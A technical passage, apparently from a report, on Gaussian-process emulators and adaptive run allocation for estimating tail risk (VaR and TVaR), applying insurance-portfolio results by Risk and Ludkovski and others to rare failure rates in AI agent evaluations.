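Here λ is the noise variance τ² divided by σ², C_g is a second kernel with its own length-scales, R is a diagonal matrix of the numbers of runs, and g controls the amount of smoothing. This has the same form as the posterior mean with μ = 0, so the fewer runs a scenario has, the more its value moves towards those of its neighbours. Using logarithms keeps the variances positive. The software then searches for the δ, g and both sets of length-scales that maximize a joint likelihood. If a model with constant noise fits the data better, the software returns that model instead.

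This model works even with one run per scenario. A single run has no sample variance, but its distance from the value predicted from neighbouring scenarios is evidence about the noise. Several large distances in one region suggest that the noise there is high.

Binois and colleagues tested the model on an epidemic simulation whose noise varied widely. Outbreaks that began with very few infected people usually died out, and those that began with many followed a nearly predictable course. For starting numbers in between, the outcome depended on chance, and the standard deviation of a single run reached 86 infections. They fitted the emulator to 1,000 starting conditions, half of them with only five runs each. Their method recovered the main features of the noise. Stochastic kriging was much less accurate, and its estimates of the mean were off even at starting conditions with 50 or 100 runs.

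The advantage of a varying-noise model over a constant-noise model can be harder to see. On a standard dataset of 133 acceleration measurements from simulated motorcycle crashes, Binois and colleagues found that both had the same average squared error. But the varying-noise model scored better on a measure that also accounts for the predicted uncertainty (4.26 against 4.59, where lower is better). An evaluator who uses the uncertainty to choose the next runs would benefit from that improvement. In Risk and Ludkovski's insurance work, the varying-noise model was also less biased than stochastic kriging.

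The method uses a single best-fitting set of noise variances, so the posterior leaves out some of the uncertainty about them. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) also models the log-variance as an unknown function, but takes a fully Bayesian approach. Pass/fail runs add a further complication, because their variance is f(z)(1 − f(z)) and so is not really a separate unknown.

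### Why repeat the same scenarios

Results from single runs are rarely close to normally distributed. A pass/fail run can only give 0 or 1, and Risk and Ludkovski describe insurance cash flows as highly non-normal too, partly because contracts contain options. Averages of many independent runs are closer to normal, by the central limit theorem. One measure of the difference is skewness, which is zero for a normal distribution and shrinks in proportion to 1/√r for an average of r runs. For a task that fails 5% of the time, the skewness is 4.1 with one run, 0.9 with 20 and 0.4 with 100. A task that fails 1% of the time needs about 100 runs to bring the skewness down to 1.

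Repeating scenarios also makes the emulator faster. Most of the computing time goes into factorizing C + Δ, and this work grows with the cube of the matrix size. Binois and colleagues prove that, for given kernel parameters and noise variances, the averages produce exactly the same posterior as the individual runs, so 100 scenarios with 25 runs each need a matrix of only 100 rows instead of 2,500. In an example from *Chapter 10 Heteroskedasticity* with 100 distinct inputs and up to 50 runs of each, this shortcut reduced the fitting time from 163 seconds to 0.03, and the estimated length-scales were the same to three decimal places.

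The computation therefore grows with the cube of the number of distinct scenarios run, and extra runs of the same scenarios add very little. Doubling that number takes about eight times as much computation, and going from 100 to 10,000 takes about a million times as much. The software must also repeat the calculation many times while it searches for the best length-scales. Risk and Ludkovski found it infeasible to fit their emulator to all 10,000 scenarios at once, so when they tested uniform sampling with an emulator, they fitted it only to the 2,000 with the worst averages. Researchers are still working on this problem, for instance in *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026).

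A long scenario list is less of a problem if most of the scenarios have not been run. Once the emulator has been fitted to n scenarios, predicting the score and uncertainty of another takes computation proportional to n². An evaluator could run 200 of 10,000 tasks and still predict the other 9,800 with little computation.

### Assumptions behind the emulator

The model assumes that the noise has mean zero and is independent from run to run. An insurer's simulator can usually be programmed to meet this assumption. In AI evaluation, grader errors like those described earlier violate it, as do rollouts that share a corrupted test environment. More runs would then narrow the emulator's uncertainty around a wrong value.

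It also assumes that scores and averages are approximately normal. In the two-scenario example, the prior gives a 34% chance that a task's failure rate is below zero. The upper end of the distribution matters more for a tail estimate. In the earlier test set where 40 of 10,000 tasks fail half the time, the scores have a mean of 0.26% and a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, so those 40 tasks are 15 standard deviations above the mean. With a prior fitted to that mean and standard deviation and no information from neighbouring tasks, one of the 40 would need about 240 runs before its estimate moved halfway from the mean to its observed rate.

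Finally, the Matérn kernel above uses one σ and one set of length-scales for the whole space of scenarios, so it assumes that scores vary as much and as quickly in one region as in another. An agent may be uniformly safe on most tasks but fail abruptly when, say, a certain tool returns an error. Long length-scales learned from the safe region would smooth over these failures, while length-scales short enough to capture them would make nearby scenarios much less useful for predicting scores elsewhere. Risk and Ludkovski acknowledge that normal noise and a uniform kernel are "likely to be violated in practice". They suggest alternatives such as heavier-tailed noise and separate Gaussian processes for different regions.

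## Deciding where the next runs go

Once the analyst has fitted an emulator to some runs, an acquisition rule uses the emulator's predictions to choose which scenarios to run next. If the tail begins at a failure rate of about 10%, a scenario with a predicted rate of 9%, give or take four percentage points, is a better candidate than one with a predicted rate of 1%, give or take one point.

### The sequential loop

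Risk and Ludkovski start from a fixed list of scenarios and a fixed total number of runs. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Choose about 1% of the scenarios, spread widely over the list, and divide 10% of the budget equally among them. This is the pilot stage.
2. Fit the emulator to the pilot results.
3. Predict the score and uncertainty of every scenario, including those with no runs, and estimate the tail quantile from these predictions.
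4. Screen out scenarios that are far from the tail.
5. Use an acquisition rule to allocate a batch of runs among the remaining scenarios.
6. Update the emulator with the new results.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out, then calculate the final estimate.

The tests covered 10,000 scenarios with a budget of only 10,000 runs. The pilot used 1,000 runs, ten in each of 100 scenarios, and the other 9,000 followed in 100 rounds of 90. In a typical case, screening after the first round cut the list to 528 scenarios.

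To spread out the pilot, they rescale the inputs to have equal standard deviations. They then go through the scenarios in random order and keep each one that is at least a set distance from all those already kept.

### Targeted mean squared error (ST-GP)

The rule that Risk and Ludkovski call ST-GP directs runs to scenarios that are both uncertain and close to the estimated quantile. Let q̂ be the current estimate of the tail quantile. Each scenario gets a weight for closeness:

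W(z) = [1/√(2π(s²(z) + ε²))] exp(−(m(z) − q̂)² / [2(s²(z) + ε²)])

The weight W(z) is a normal density that is highest when the predicted score m(z) equals q̂. Early on, ε, the standard error of q̂, is large, so scenarios over a wide range of predicted scores get substantial weight. The range narrows as the estimate improves. Multiplying W(z) by the posterior variance s²(z) gives the targeted mean squared error.

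The simplest rule would be to run the scenario where this product is largest. But a run also reduces the uncertainty of similar scenarios. In the earlier two-task example, 200 runs of task A lowered the standard deviation for task B from 0.050 to 0.036. ST-GP counts these effects by choosing the scenario z that minimizes

H(z) = (1/N) Σₙ V(zₙ; z) W(zₙ)

where V(zₙ; z) is the posterior variance that scenario zₙ would have if z received the whole next batch. The analyst can calculate V before running anything. A scenario with many uncertain neighbours near the quantile can therefore be a better choice than an isolated one with a higher variance.

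### Contour uncertainty (SE-GP)

SE-GP measures only the uncertainty about whether a scenario's score is above or below the estimated quantile, q̂, not how far the score might be from its prediction. Risk and Ludkovski based it on a method from *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure* (Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues, 2010). If p is the probability that the score exceeds q̂, the variance of the yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p). This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half, and close to zero when the emulator is nearly certain either way.

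The rule again looks one batch ahead and minimizes

H(z) = (1/N) Σₙ P(zₙ; z) [1 − P(zₙ; z)], where P(zₙ; z) = Φ((m(zₙ) − q̂) / √V(zₙ; z))

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The paper's printed formula for P divides by V instead of its square root, which is a mistake. (Its formula for the current p correctly divides by the standard deviation.) The difference matters when scores are failure rates. For a task predicted at 9% with a standard deviation of 4 points and a quantile of 10%, the correct formula gives P = Φ(−0.25), or 40%. The printed one gives Φ(−6.25), which is practically zero, so a borderline task would look settled.

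### Allocating a whole batch (SV-GP and SR-GP)

ST-GP and SE-GP give the entire batch to one scenario. SV-GP divides it among many, in the way that most reduces the variance of the final estimate. That estimate is a weighted sum of the emulator's predictions, and each prediction depends linearly on the observed averages. So the estimate is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the averages. If uₙ is the weight on the average of scenario n, the noise contributes a variance of

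Σₙ uₙ² τ²(zₙ) / (rₙ + r′ₙ)

where rₙ is the number of runs so far and r′ₙ the number in the next batch. With the weights held fixed, this is smallest when each scenario's total number of runs is proportional to |uₙ| τ(zₙ), its influence on the estimate times the standard deviation of one run.

For example, suppose two tasks have equal weights and fail 50% and 10% of the time. Their run-to-run standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so their total runs should be in the ratio 5 to 3. If they have already had 20 and 80 runs and the next batch contains 60, the ideal totals are 100 and 60. The second task has already had more than 60 runs, so the first gets the whole batch.

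The formula holds the kernel, the noise variances and the weights fixed, although they all change as results arrive, so the analyst still needs several rounds. SV-GP also requires at least one run in every scenario it considers, so it tries many more scenarios than ST-GP. When estimating VaR for the option portfolio, it had used about 305 distinct scenarios by the end, compared with about 122 for ST-GP.

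SR-GP is much simpler. It ranks the scenarios by predicted score and divides the batch equally among those between two ranks chosen by the analyst. It ignores uncertainty. To estimate the 50th worst score, Risk and Ludkovski tried ranks 26 to 75, and also rank 50 alone. They repeatedly adjusted the ranks for each test problem, which an evaluator who doesn't know the true answer can't do.

### From VaR to TVaR

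For VaR, the evaluator needs an accurate score near the cutoff. For TVaR, the evaluator needs accurate scores throughout the tail, including for scenarios that are obviously in it. ST-GP therefore replaces the weight W with

W_TVaR(z) = [1/√(2π(s²(z) + ε²))] Φ((m(z) − q̂) / √(s²(z) + ε²))

The curve is now S-shaped instead of bell-shaped, and it stays high for scores far above the cutoff. The table compares four invented tasks when q̂ is 10% and ε is 2 percentage points. Each column shows a task's current contribution to the quantity the rule is meant to reduce, relative to the borderline task's contribution.

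| Task | Predicted failure rate | Standard deviation | ST-GP for VaR | SE-GP for VaR | ST-GP for TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2% | 2 points | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Not yet run | 4% | 5 points | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Borderline | 9% | 4 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe | 30% | 6 points | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3.9 |

VaR weights give the severe task almost no priority, because it is in the tail whether its true rate is 20% or 40%, while TVaR weights give it the highest priority. Risk and Ludkovski also suggest combining the two sets of weights. In side experiments, ST-GP estimated TVaR better when 10–30% of the weight came from the VaR formula.

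To estimate TVaR, SV-GP needs only different weights in the final estimate, equal across the 50 worst predicted scenarios. SR-GP needs a different band of ranks, such as 1 to 75. SE-GP is harder to adapt. Its TVaR version sums P instead of P(1 − P), but more runs barely change P when a scenario is almost certainly in the tail, so the rule still gives the worst scenarios too few runs. In one representative test, it added only about a dozen scenarios to the pilot ones and estimated TVaR poorly.

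### The threshold is unknown and moves

Most related methods start with a known threshold. Bect and colleagues use a strategy called stepwise uncertainty reduction to estimate the probability that a system's output exceeds a given limit, as an engineer might for the load on a structure. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a tutorial, explains that this strategy treats the estimated failure probability as a random variable and chooses the next point expected to reduce its uncertainty most. ST-GP also comes from a known-threshold method, by Picheny and colleagues (2010), who worked with noise-free simulations and recommended fixing ε at 5% of the range of outputs.

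In a VaR calculation, the threshold is the quantile itself, which depends on every scenario's score. If new runs reveal ten more tasks with failure rates above q̂, ten others drop out of the worst 50 and the quantile rises. Some of the runs near the old value were then in the wrong place. In a test on the option portfolio, where the true VaR was a loss of 4,052, ST-GP underestimated the loss by 166 on average after the first round and by 28 after the hundredth. Risk and Ludkovski let ε shrink during the procedure because the early estimates are less accurate.

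Other methods can also handle an unknown threshold. Labopin-Richard and Picheny (2016), in *Sequential design of experiments for estimating percentiles of black-box functions*, also use a Gaussian process to estimate a quantile, but for deterministic functions. Giles and Haji-Ali (2018), in *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation*, combine adaptive inner sampling with a root-finding search for the threshold that scenarios exceed with probability α.

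An AI evaluator could sometimes avoid the difficulty by estimating what share of tasks exceed a fixed failure rate. If a company decides that no task should fail more than 5% of the time, for example, the analyst can use 5% in place of q̂ throughout. However, the resulting share doesn't show how badly the worst tasks fail.

### Liu and Staum's three stages

Liu and Staum (2009), in *Estimating Expected Shortfall with Stochastic Kriging*, use three stages instead of a hundred rounds. In the first, they run a pilot on spread-out scenarios and fit an emulator. In the second, they draw several hundred possible sets of scores from the posterior, count how often each scenario falls in the tail, and run the ones that fall there most often. In the third, they divide the remaining budget to minimize the variance of the TVaR estimate. SV-GP extends this last stage to many rounds.

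In the example with 1,000 scenarios and two million runs, the plan was to give 5,000 runs to each of 50 pilot scenarios and 30 second-stage scenarios, for a total of 400,000 runs, or a fifth of the budget. Using fewer stages reduces computation and makes it easier to run simulations in parallel. But the choice of scenarios is final after the second stage, so the third cannot add a tail scenario that the earlier stages missed.

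### Allocating runs without an emulator

Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2011), in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, estimate the probability of a loss above a fixed threshold c without an emulator. They give every scenario a few initial runs. Each further run goes to the scenario with the smallest value of

rᵢ |ȳᵢ − c| / σᵢ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of one run. To see why, suppose the current average is above c. One more result y changes it to (rᵢȳᵢ + y)/(rᵢ + 1), which is below c only if y is more than rᵢ(ȳᵢ − c) below c. The formula measures that distance in standard deviations, so the smallest value marks the scenario that one more run is most likely to move across the threshold.

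With a threshold of 10%, a task with 20 runs and a failure rate of 15% has a value of 2.8. A task with 50 runs and a failure rate of 11% has a lower value, 1.6, so it gets the next run even though it has already had more runs.

For a simplified version of this rule with normal noise, Broadie and colleagues proved that the RMSE falls roughly as the budget to the power −2/5, compared with −1/3 for the best uniform design. Halving the error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many runs, compared with eight times as many for the uniform design. The rule also needs very little computation.

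The rule has two drawbacks for rare AI failures. First, every scenario needs initial runs, and two runs in each of 10,000 scenarios would use twice Risk and Ludkovski's whole budget. Second, a task that passes all its initial runs has a sample standard deviation of zero, which makes its value in the formula infinite, so it never gets another run. When Risk and Ludkovski test the rule, they avoid this division by zero by averaging each scenario's variance with the overall variance. But without an emulator, the rule still does not identify which of the tasks with no failures resemble tasks that fail.

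### Pilot size, batch size and refitting

Risk and Ludkovski say that the pilot should in principle be as small as possible, since later runs are better targeted, but that the emulator needs enough data for a decent first estimate of the length-scales. They leave the best size open. Liu and Staum recommend using enough pilot scenarios to show roughly where the tail is, with at least ten runs each, and suggest keeping the first two stages under half the budget.

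For rare pass/fail failures, a pilot of 100 scenarios with ten runs each is probably too small. In the earlier test set, only 100 of 10,000 tasks ever fail, so a random pilot of 100 tasks would contain one of them on average and none about 36% of the time. A pilot that records no failures gives the emulator no basis for choosing which scenarios to run next.

Batch size seems to matter less. When Risk and Ludkovski cut the batch from 90 runs to nine, ST-GP often picked the same scenario several times in a row, and accuracy did not change significantly. They report that batches of 10% of the post-pilot budget also lose little accuracy. Larger batches suit agent evaluations, where rollouts can be slow but many can run at once. Splitting each batch over several scenarios also helps with parallel work. *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes* (Sorokin and Rao, 2023)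 proposes a rule for this purpose that selects several points per round, again assuming a known threshold.

Updating the emulator after each batch is quick if the kernel stays the same, especially when the batch only adds runs to scenarios already in use. Re-estimating the length-scales takes much longer. Risk and Ludkovski re-estimated them every ten rounds. They also suggest doing so after 2%, 4%, 8% and so on of the budget has been used, because early refits are quicker and the length-scales are least certain at the start.

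The evaluator can also stop searching before the budget runs out. In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2025) recalculate their estimate after every ten new points. They end the search when two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than one standard error, provided they have seen at least ten failures. They then use the remaining runs on the cases the emulator finds hardest to classify. Their simulations are noise-free, so an AI evaluator would need to require more than ten failures before stopping. A stable estimate can still be wrong if all the failures came from one part of the tail.

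### Failure clusters that the pilot misses

All four rules depend on the emulator's current predictions, so they can miss a group of failures that those predictions don't reflect. In the earlier test set, 40 tasks fail half the time and 60 fail 10% of the time. Suppose the 40 are similar to one another but not to the 60, perhaps because they all involve the same unusual tool. A random pilot of 100 tasks would miss all 40 about two times in three. A spread-out pilot is more likely to include at least one of them if the cluster is far from everything else in the emulator's inputs, but not if the cluster is small and surrounded by safe tasks.

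Suppose the pilot misses the cluster but finds some of the 60 milder tasks, and the procedure correctly puts the quantile at 10%. With no failures nearby, the emulator predicts a task in the cluster from the prior alone. If the prior mean is 0.1% and the prior standard deviation is 0.8 points, roughly what the other 9,960 tasks would suggest, the task's prediction is about 12 standard deviations below the quantile. Screening removes the task, and running unrelated tasks does not change its prediction. Refitting the kernel might raise the prior standard deviation enough to bring the task back.

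The final VaR would be correct, because the 50th worst task does fail 10% of the time. But the evaluator would report a TVaR of 10% instead of 42%, with a small standard error.

Risk and Ludkovski's option portfolio was an easier case. Its losses are worst in one corner of the scenario space, where one share price is low and the other is high, so even a sparse pilot shows roughly where to run more scenarios. About 22 scenarios beyond the 100 in the pilot were enough for ST-GP. Even in this case, the version of SR-GP that ran only the scenario ranked 50th failed to converge in some trials.

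Booth and Renganathan had a more serious failure when they fit the first emulator to random draws from the input distribution. Nearly all the draws were ordinary cases, so the first fit was very poor, and later acquisitions could not correct it. They now start with points spread over the whole range of inputs, regardless of how likely those inputs are.

One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for scenarios chosen at random, regardless of the emulator's predictions. Risk and Ludkovski's loop has no such reserve. A reserve works best when each run goes to a different scenario. If the reserve is 1,000 runs, doing ten runs on each of 100 random tasks would reveal no failure from the cluster of 40 about 67% of the time. Doing one run on each of 1,000 random tasks would reduce that to 13%.

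The evaluator should then repeat any randomly chosen task that fails, even if the acquisition rule would not select it. With the prior above, one failure raises a task's estimate only to about 6%, which still appears to be five standard deviations below the tail. If the task actually fails half the time, ten more runs would produce about five failures, showing that the 6% estimate is far too low.

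The reserve is much less effective against very small clusters. Five tasks that each failed half the time would raise the TVaR from 10% to 14%, but 1,000 single runs would miss them 77% of the time. To find clusters this small, the evaluator needs either many more random runs or some other reason to suspect those tasks. Random runs can also help to check the final estimate.

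## Computing the tail estimate, and the savings measured on insurance portfolios

After the runs, the evaluator has a predicted score and an uncertainty for every scenario, and must combine them into one estimate of the tail. The simplest way is to sort the predictions and take the 50th worst of 10,000. This usually makes the tail look milder than it is, because the emulator pulls its predictions towards the mean.

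### Sorting, averaging or simulating

Sorting the posterior means takes almost no computation, but the VaR estimate then depends on the single scenario at the chosen rank, and a few more runs can put a different scenario there.

Risk and Ludkovski therefore average over neighbouring ranks, using weights that Harrell and Davis proposed in 1982. The weight on rank n is

w₍ₙ₎ = ∫ Beta(t; (N+1)α, (N+1)(1−α)) dt, integrated from (n−1)/N to n/N

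where Beta(t; a, b) is the density of a beta distribution. These are the standard parameters, as in *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design* (2015). (Risk and Ludkovski's printed formula has αN where α should be, which would make one parameter negative.) With 10,000 scenarios and α = 0.005, rank 50 gets about 5.7% of the weight, and ranks 37 to 64 share about 95%.

In Risk and Ludkovski's experiments, these weights gave a smaller bias and standard error than the single rank. But according to *Global comparisons of medians and other quantiles in a one-way design*, no quantile estimator is always the most efficient, and the ordinary sample median is more efficient than the Harrell-Davis version when the tails are heavy enough. Averaging can also distort the estimate where failure rates change sharply between neighboring ranks. In the earlier test set, 40 tasks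 fail half the time and the next 60 fail 10% of the time, so the VaR is 10%. The 40 worse tasks would get about 7% of the weight, so the estimate would be 12.8% even if the evaluator knew every score exactly.

TVaR already averages 50 scenarios, so Risk and Ludkovski use the plain mean of the 50 worst predictions.

Both methods treat the predictions as if they were the actual scores. Suppose two tasks each have a predicted failure rate of 10%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points and independent errors. Sorting the predictions gives 10% for the higher rate. But the true rates almost certainly differ, and the expected value of the higher one is 12.3%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that expected value is 11.0%.

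To allow for this, the analyst can draw a set of scores for all scenarios jointly from the posterior, so that the scores of similar scenarios rise and fall together. The analyst finds the 50th worst score in that set, repeats the process with perhaps 1,000 sets, and averages the results. The spread of the 1,000 quantiles also gives an interval. In principle this is the right estimator, because the posterior mean of the quantile is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Ginestet (2011) explains in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* that this mean generally differs from the quantile of the posterior means.

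The joint draws need a covariance matrix with a row and a column for every scenario. Risk and Ludkovski chose weighted ranks as a much cheaper substitute. Another cheap option is to find the level t at which the expected share of scenarios above t equals α:

(1/N) Σₙ Φ((m(zₙ) − t) / s(zₙ)) = α

This needs only the separate means and standard deviations. Ginestet tested a closely related method, the triple-goal estimator, on simulated data and found its quantiles close to optimal.

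### The standard error

If the estimate is a weighted sum of posterior means, with weight wₙ on scenario n, its variance is

s²(R̂) = Σₙ Σₖ wₙ wₖ K(zₙ, zₖ), where K(z, z′) = C(z, z′) − c(z) (C + Δ)⁻¹ c(z′)ᵀ

K is the posterior covariance between two scores, and K(z, z) is the posterior variance s²(z) from before. The covariances can greatly affect the standard error of a TVaR estimate. Suppose the estimate averages 50 tasks, each with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The standard error is 0.7 points if their errors are independent, but 3.6 points if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

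The formula holds the weights fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that some scenarios in the sum don't belong in the tail. It also treats the kernel as known and has no term for bias.

### Raw averages exaggerate the tail and smoothing understates it

In the normal example used earlier to check the bias formula for uniform sampling, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise in each ten-run average has a variance of 0.4. If the emulator uses this distribution of true scores as its prior but gets no information from neighbouring scenarios, its posterior mean for each scenario is the ten-run average divided by 1.4.

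| Scores used | Standard deviation across scenarios | Quantile at α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 1.18 | 3.05 |
| True scores | 1 | 2.58 |
| Posterior means | 0.85 | 2.18 |
| Draws from the posterior | 1 | 2.58 |

Shrinkage changes the error from +0.47 to −0.40. It makes each score more accurate on average, but it is not designed to match the right quantile. The problem also arises when the distributions are not normal. A theorem by Louis and Ghosh, which Ginestet presents, shows that posterior means vary less between scenarios than the true scores are expected to, unless the data leave no uncertainty about how the scores differ.

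More runs in the tail reduce both errors. With 1,000 runs of a scenario instead of ten, the emulator would divide its average by only 1.004. This is probably why adaptive sampling left so little bias in the insurance tests below. The emulator still heavily shrinks its estimate for a tail scenario with few or no runs.

An engineering example shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments* (2018) estimates the 95% quantile of the peak temperature in a simulated nuclear reactor accident, with 27 uncertain inputs and 500 simulations. A larger set of 1,100 simulations gave a reference value of 742.3°C. Sorting the posterior means gave about 736°C with either of two emulators. Simulating from the posterior gave 741.5°C with a varying-noise emulator, but 747.1°C with a constant-noise one, whose 90% interval just missed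 the reference value. (The target in that study includes the variation that the emulator treats as noise, so the draws include it too. An evaluator who wants the quantile of f(z) should leave run-to-run noise out.)

So simulation can overestimate the tail if the emulator's uncertainties are too wide. Suppose 9,900 tasks in a 10,000-task list never fail, and a poor emulator predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for each, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. On average, about 66 of them would exceed 10% in each draw, which is enough to fill the worst 0.5% of the list (50 tasks).

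One can also stretch the posterior means around their average until their variance matches the expected variance of the true scores. In the normal example this means multiplying by 1.18, which gives exactly 2.58. Ginestet warns that this can work badly when the true distribution is very skewed, as it is for rare failure rates. Adaptive sampling makes this problem worse, because the same factor would apply to neglected scenarios and to those with thousands of runs.

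An analyst can also leave the emulator out of the final estimate. *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation* (2008) uses a coarse model to help decide where to run the full simulation, for instance by sorting inputs into groups and sampling more heavily from the important ones. It then computes the estimate from the full simulation's results, reweighted to correct for the uneven sampling. A poor coarse model makes this estimate noisier but not systematically too low. However, the method assumes noise-free simulations, so run-to-run noise would still exaggerate the tail.

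### The option portfolio

Risk and Ludkovski's first test is a portfolio whose two risk factors are the prices of two shares. It holds 100 call options on one share and has sold 50 on the other. A call option pays the amount by which the share price exceeds a fixed level, so the largest losses come when the first share's price is low and the second's is high. The Black-Scholes formula gives the exact value of the portfolio in every scenario, so the true VaR is known.

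The experiment used 10,000 scenarios, 10,000 runs and α = 0.005, and repeated every method 100 times with fresh runs but the same scenarios. The noise was severe near the quantile, where a single run had a standard deviation of roughly 4,000, about as large as the true VaR of 4,052.

The table gives the RMSE of each method for this portfolio and for the annuity described below. The narrow version of SR-GP used rank 50 alone for VaR and ranks 1 to 50 for TVaR. The wide version used ranks 26 to 75 for VaR and ranks 1 to 75 for TVaR.

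| Allocation | Options, VaR | Options, TVaR | Annuity, VaR | Annuity, TVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GP | 50.6 | 61.5 | 0.040 | 0.047 |
| SV-GP | 60.5 | 56.7 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| SE-GP | 74.0 | 95.7 | 0.046 | 0.285 |
| SR-GP, narrow | 69.7 | 61.9 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| SR-GP, wide | 50.5 | 62.1 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| Three stages | 60.8 | 63.2 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Two stages | 68.5 | 64.9 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
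| Uniform, with emulator | 2,965 | 3,003 | 0.585 | 0.671 |
| Uniform, no emulator | 6,578 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Plain nested simulation still had an RMSE of 92 with a million runs, so ST-GP did better with a hundredth as many runs. An analyst who already knew which scenario was the 50th worst, and used all 10,000 runs on it, would have had an RMSE of 46.8.

ST-GP came this close by concentrating its runs. In one representative trial, 93% of the runs after the pilot went to scenarios whose true rank was between 25 and 75, and a single scenario received 3,790 runs. Even the two-stage method, which runs a pilot and then divides the rest of the budget equally among the 100 worst predicted scenarios, was about 40 times as accurate as uniform sampling with an emulator. Most of the benefit came from dropping mild scenarios after the pilot, rather than from the later rounds.

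The uniform emulator was at a disadvantage, however, because Risk and Ludkovski fitted it only to the 2,000 worst results. With one run per scenario, many of those results were bad only by chance, so selecting them probably exaggerated the losses. The emulator's standard error didn't reveal the problem, because it averaged about 560 while the typical error was 2,965.

The standard errors were much more accurate for the adaptive methods. ST-GP's reported standard error averaged 48.6, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 50.6 across trials. The corresponding figures for SV-GP were 48.3 and 56.5. Risk and Ludkovski suggest that SV-GP's standard error may be too low because the method chooses runs to minimize it.

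The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. With 100 trials, an RMSE has a sampling error of about 7%, and when Risk and Ludkovski ran ST-GP again with smaller batches, its RMSE was 59.2. They write in their conclusion that SV-GP had the lowest RMSE in both case studies, but for the option VaR, ST-GP and the wide version of SR-GP both had lower RMSEs.

### The annuity

The second test involves valuing a pension that will pay a 55-year-old from age 65 until death. Three risk factors describe interest rates and three describe mortality, using data from England and Wales. Losses are largest when rates are low and people live longer than expected. The numbers of scenarios and runs, and the value of α, were the same as in the first test.

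Because no formula gives the true answer here, Risk and Ludkovski used 20 million runs and a cautious version of SR-GP, covering ranks 1 to 200, to obtain reference values of 16.05 for VaR and 16.37 for TVaR. With that many runs, noise and shrinkage should be negligible. But the reference comes from the same kind of emulator as the methods it is used to evaluate, so it would also leave out any tail scenarios that all of them missed.

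SV-GP had the lowest RMSE for both quantities. For VaR it was only 6% better than ST-GP, a difference within the sampling error. Uniform sampling with an emulator was about 15 times worse. Risk and Ludkovski did not report plain nested simulation for the annuity, so they compared emulators with it only on the two-factor option portfolio.

SE-GP failed on the annuity's TVaR. Its RMSE was 0.285, seven times that of SV-GP. It used only about 102 distinct scenarios on average, about 100 of them from the pilot. This is the weakness of SE-GP's TVaR version described earlier. In this case, the large error was visible in the standard error, which averaged 0.272.

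In the annuity test, the 10,000 simulations took about two minutes, but the complete ST-GP procedure took five and a half, and SV-GP took nearly seven. The three-stage method took just under two minutes, and its RMSE for VaR was only about 8% higher than ST-GP's. For the option portfolio, each run took half a millisecond, so a million plain runs would take less than nine minutes. The emulator may therefore have saved little time there. If each run were an agent rollout lasting minutes, the emulator's computing time would hardly matter.

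### How much came from the emulator

Risk and Ludkovski put the savings over plain nested simulation at two orders of magnitude, attributing a factor of about ten to adaptive allocation and a factor of five to smoothing. The option portfolio results support the overall figure well. If plain nested simulation kept improving at the rate it did between 500,000 and a million runs, it would need roughly two million runs to match what ST-GP achieves with 10,000.

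The factor of five for smoothing is close to the best case. It comes from comparing two uniform designs, one that used raw averages and one that fitted an emulator to them:

| Total runs | Uniform, no emulator | Uniform, with emulator | Adaptive, no emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6,578 | 2,965 | – |
| 50,000 | 1,569 | 345 | 187 |
| 100,000 | 760 | 149 | 62 |
| 200,000 | 384 | 113 | 43 |
| 500,000 | 164 | 77 | 22 |
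| 1,000,000 | 92 | 67 | 14 |

With 100,000 runs, the emulator is as accurate as raw averages from about 560,000, a saving of more than five times. With 10,000 runs, it matches raw averages from only about 25,000. (Interpolating between the rows gives these equivalents.)

The last column shows the rule by Broadie and colleagues, which sends runs to scenarios near the threshold without an emulator. At 50,000 runs it was about as accurate as uniform sampling with 430,000, so the claim of a tenfold saving from adaptive allocation is reasonable. It was also more accurate than the uniform emulator at every budget from 50,000 runs up. However, the rule's initial runs use up any budget of 20,000 runs or fewer.

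An evaluator who can already allocate runs adaptively should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure. The adaptive rule without an emulator would need about 150,000 runs to match ST-GP, so adding the emulator cut the number of runs by a factor of about 15. That is still a larger saving than smoothing achieved with uniform sampling. The emulator saves more runs when it is also used to choose them, because it can rule out scenarios that have never been run.

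### Whether the estimates are unbiased

Risk and Ludkovski also conclude that the emulator gives "essentially unbiased" estimates, but they note that every method in the option study, except the hypothetical one with perfect information, tended to underestimate the capital an insurer would need.

Part of the explanation is that the two comparisons use different targets to measure error. The main comparison calculates RMSEs against 4,032, the value obtained by applying the Harrell-Davis weights to the exact scores, rather than the true VaR of 4,052. ST-GP has almost no bias by that standard. In the separate comparison of emulators, ST-GP underestimated the loss by 28, apparently measured from the true VaR, and its RMSE was 58 instead of 51. Averaging over ranks therefore accounts for about 20 of the 28, and the remaining 8 is small enough to be chance.

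Other methods were biased even when measured against the lower target. Their RMSEs and standard deviations imply a bias of about 22 for SV-GP, 30 for the narrow version of SR-GP and 54 for SE-GP. These errors are small relative to a VaR of 4,052 and far smaller than those of uniform sampling, but they make the portfolio look safer than it is. An evaluator with the same bias would report failure rates that are too low.

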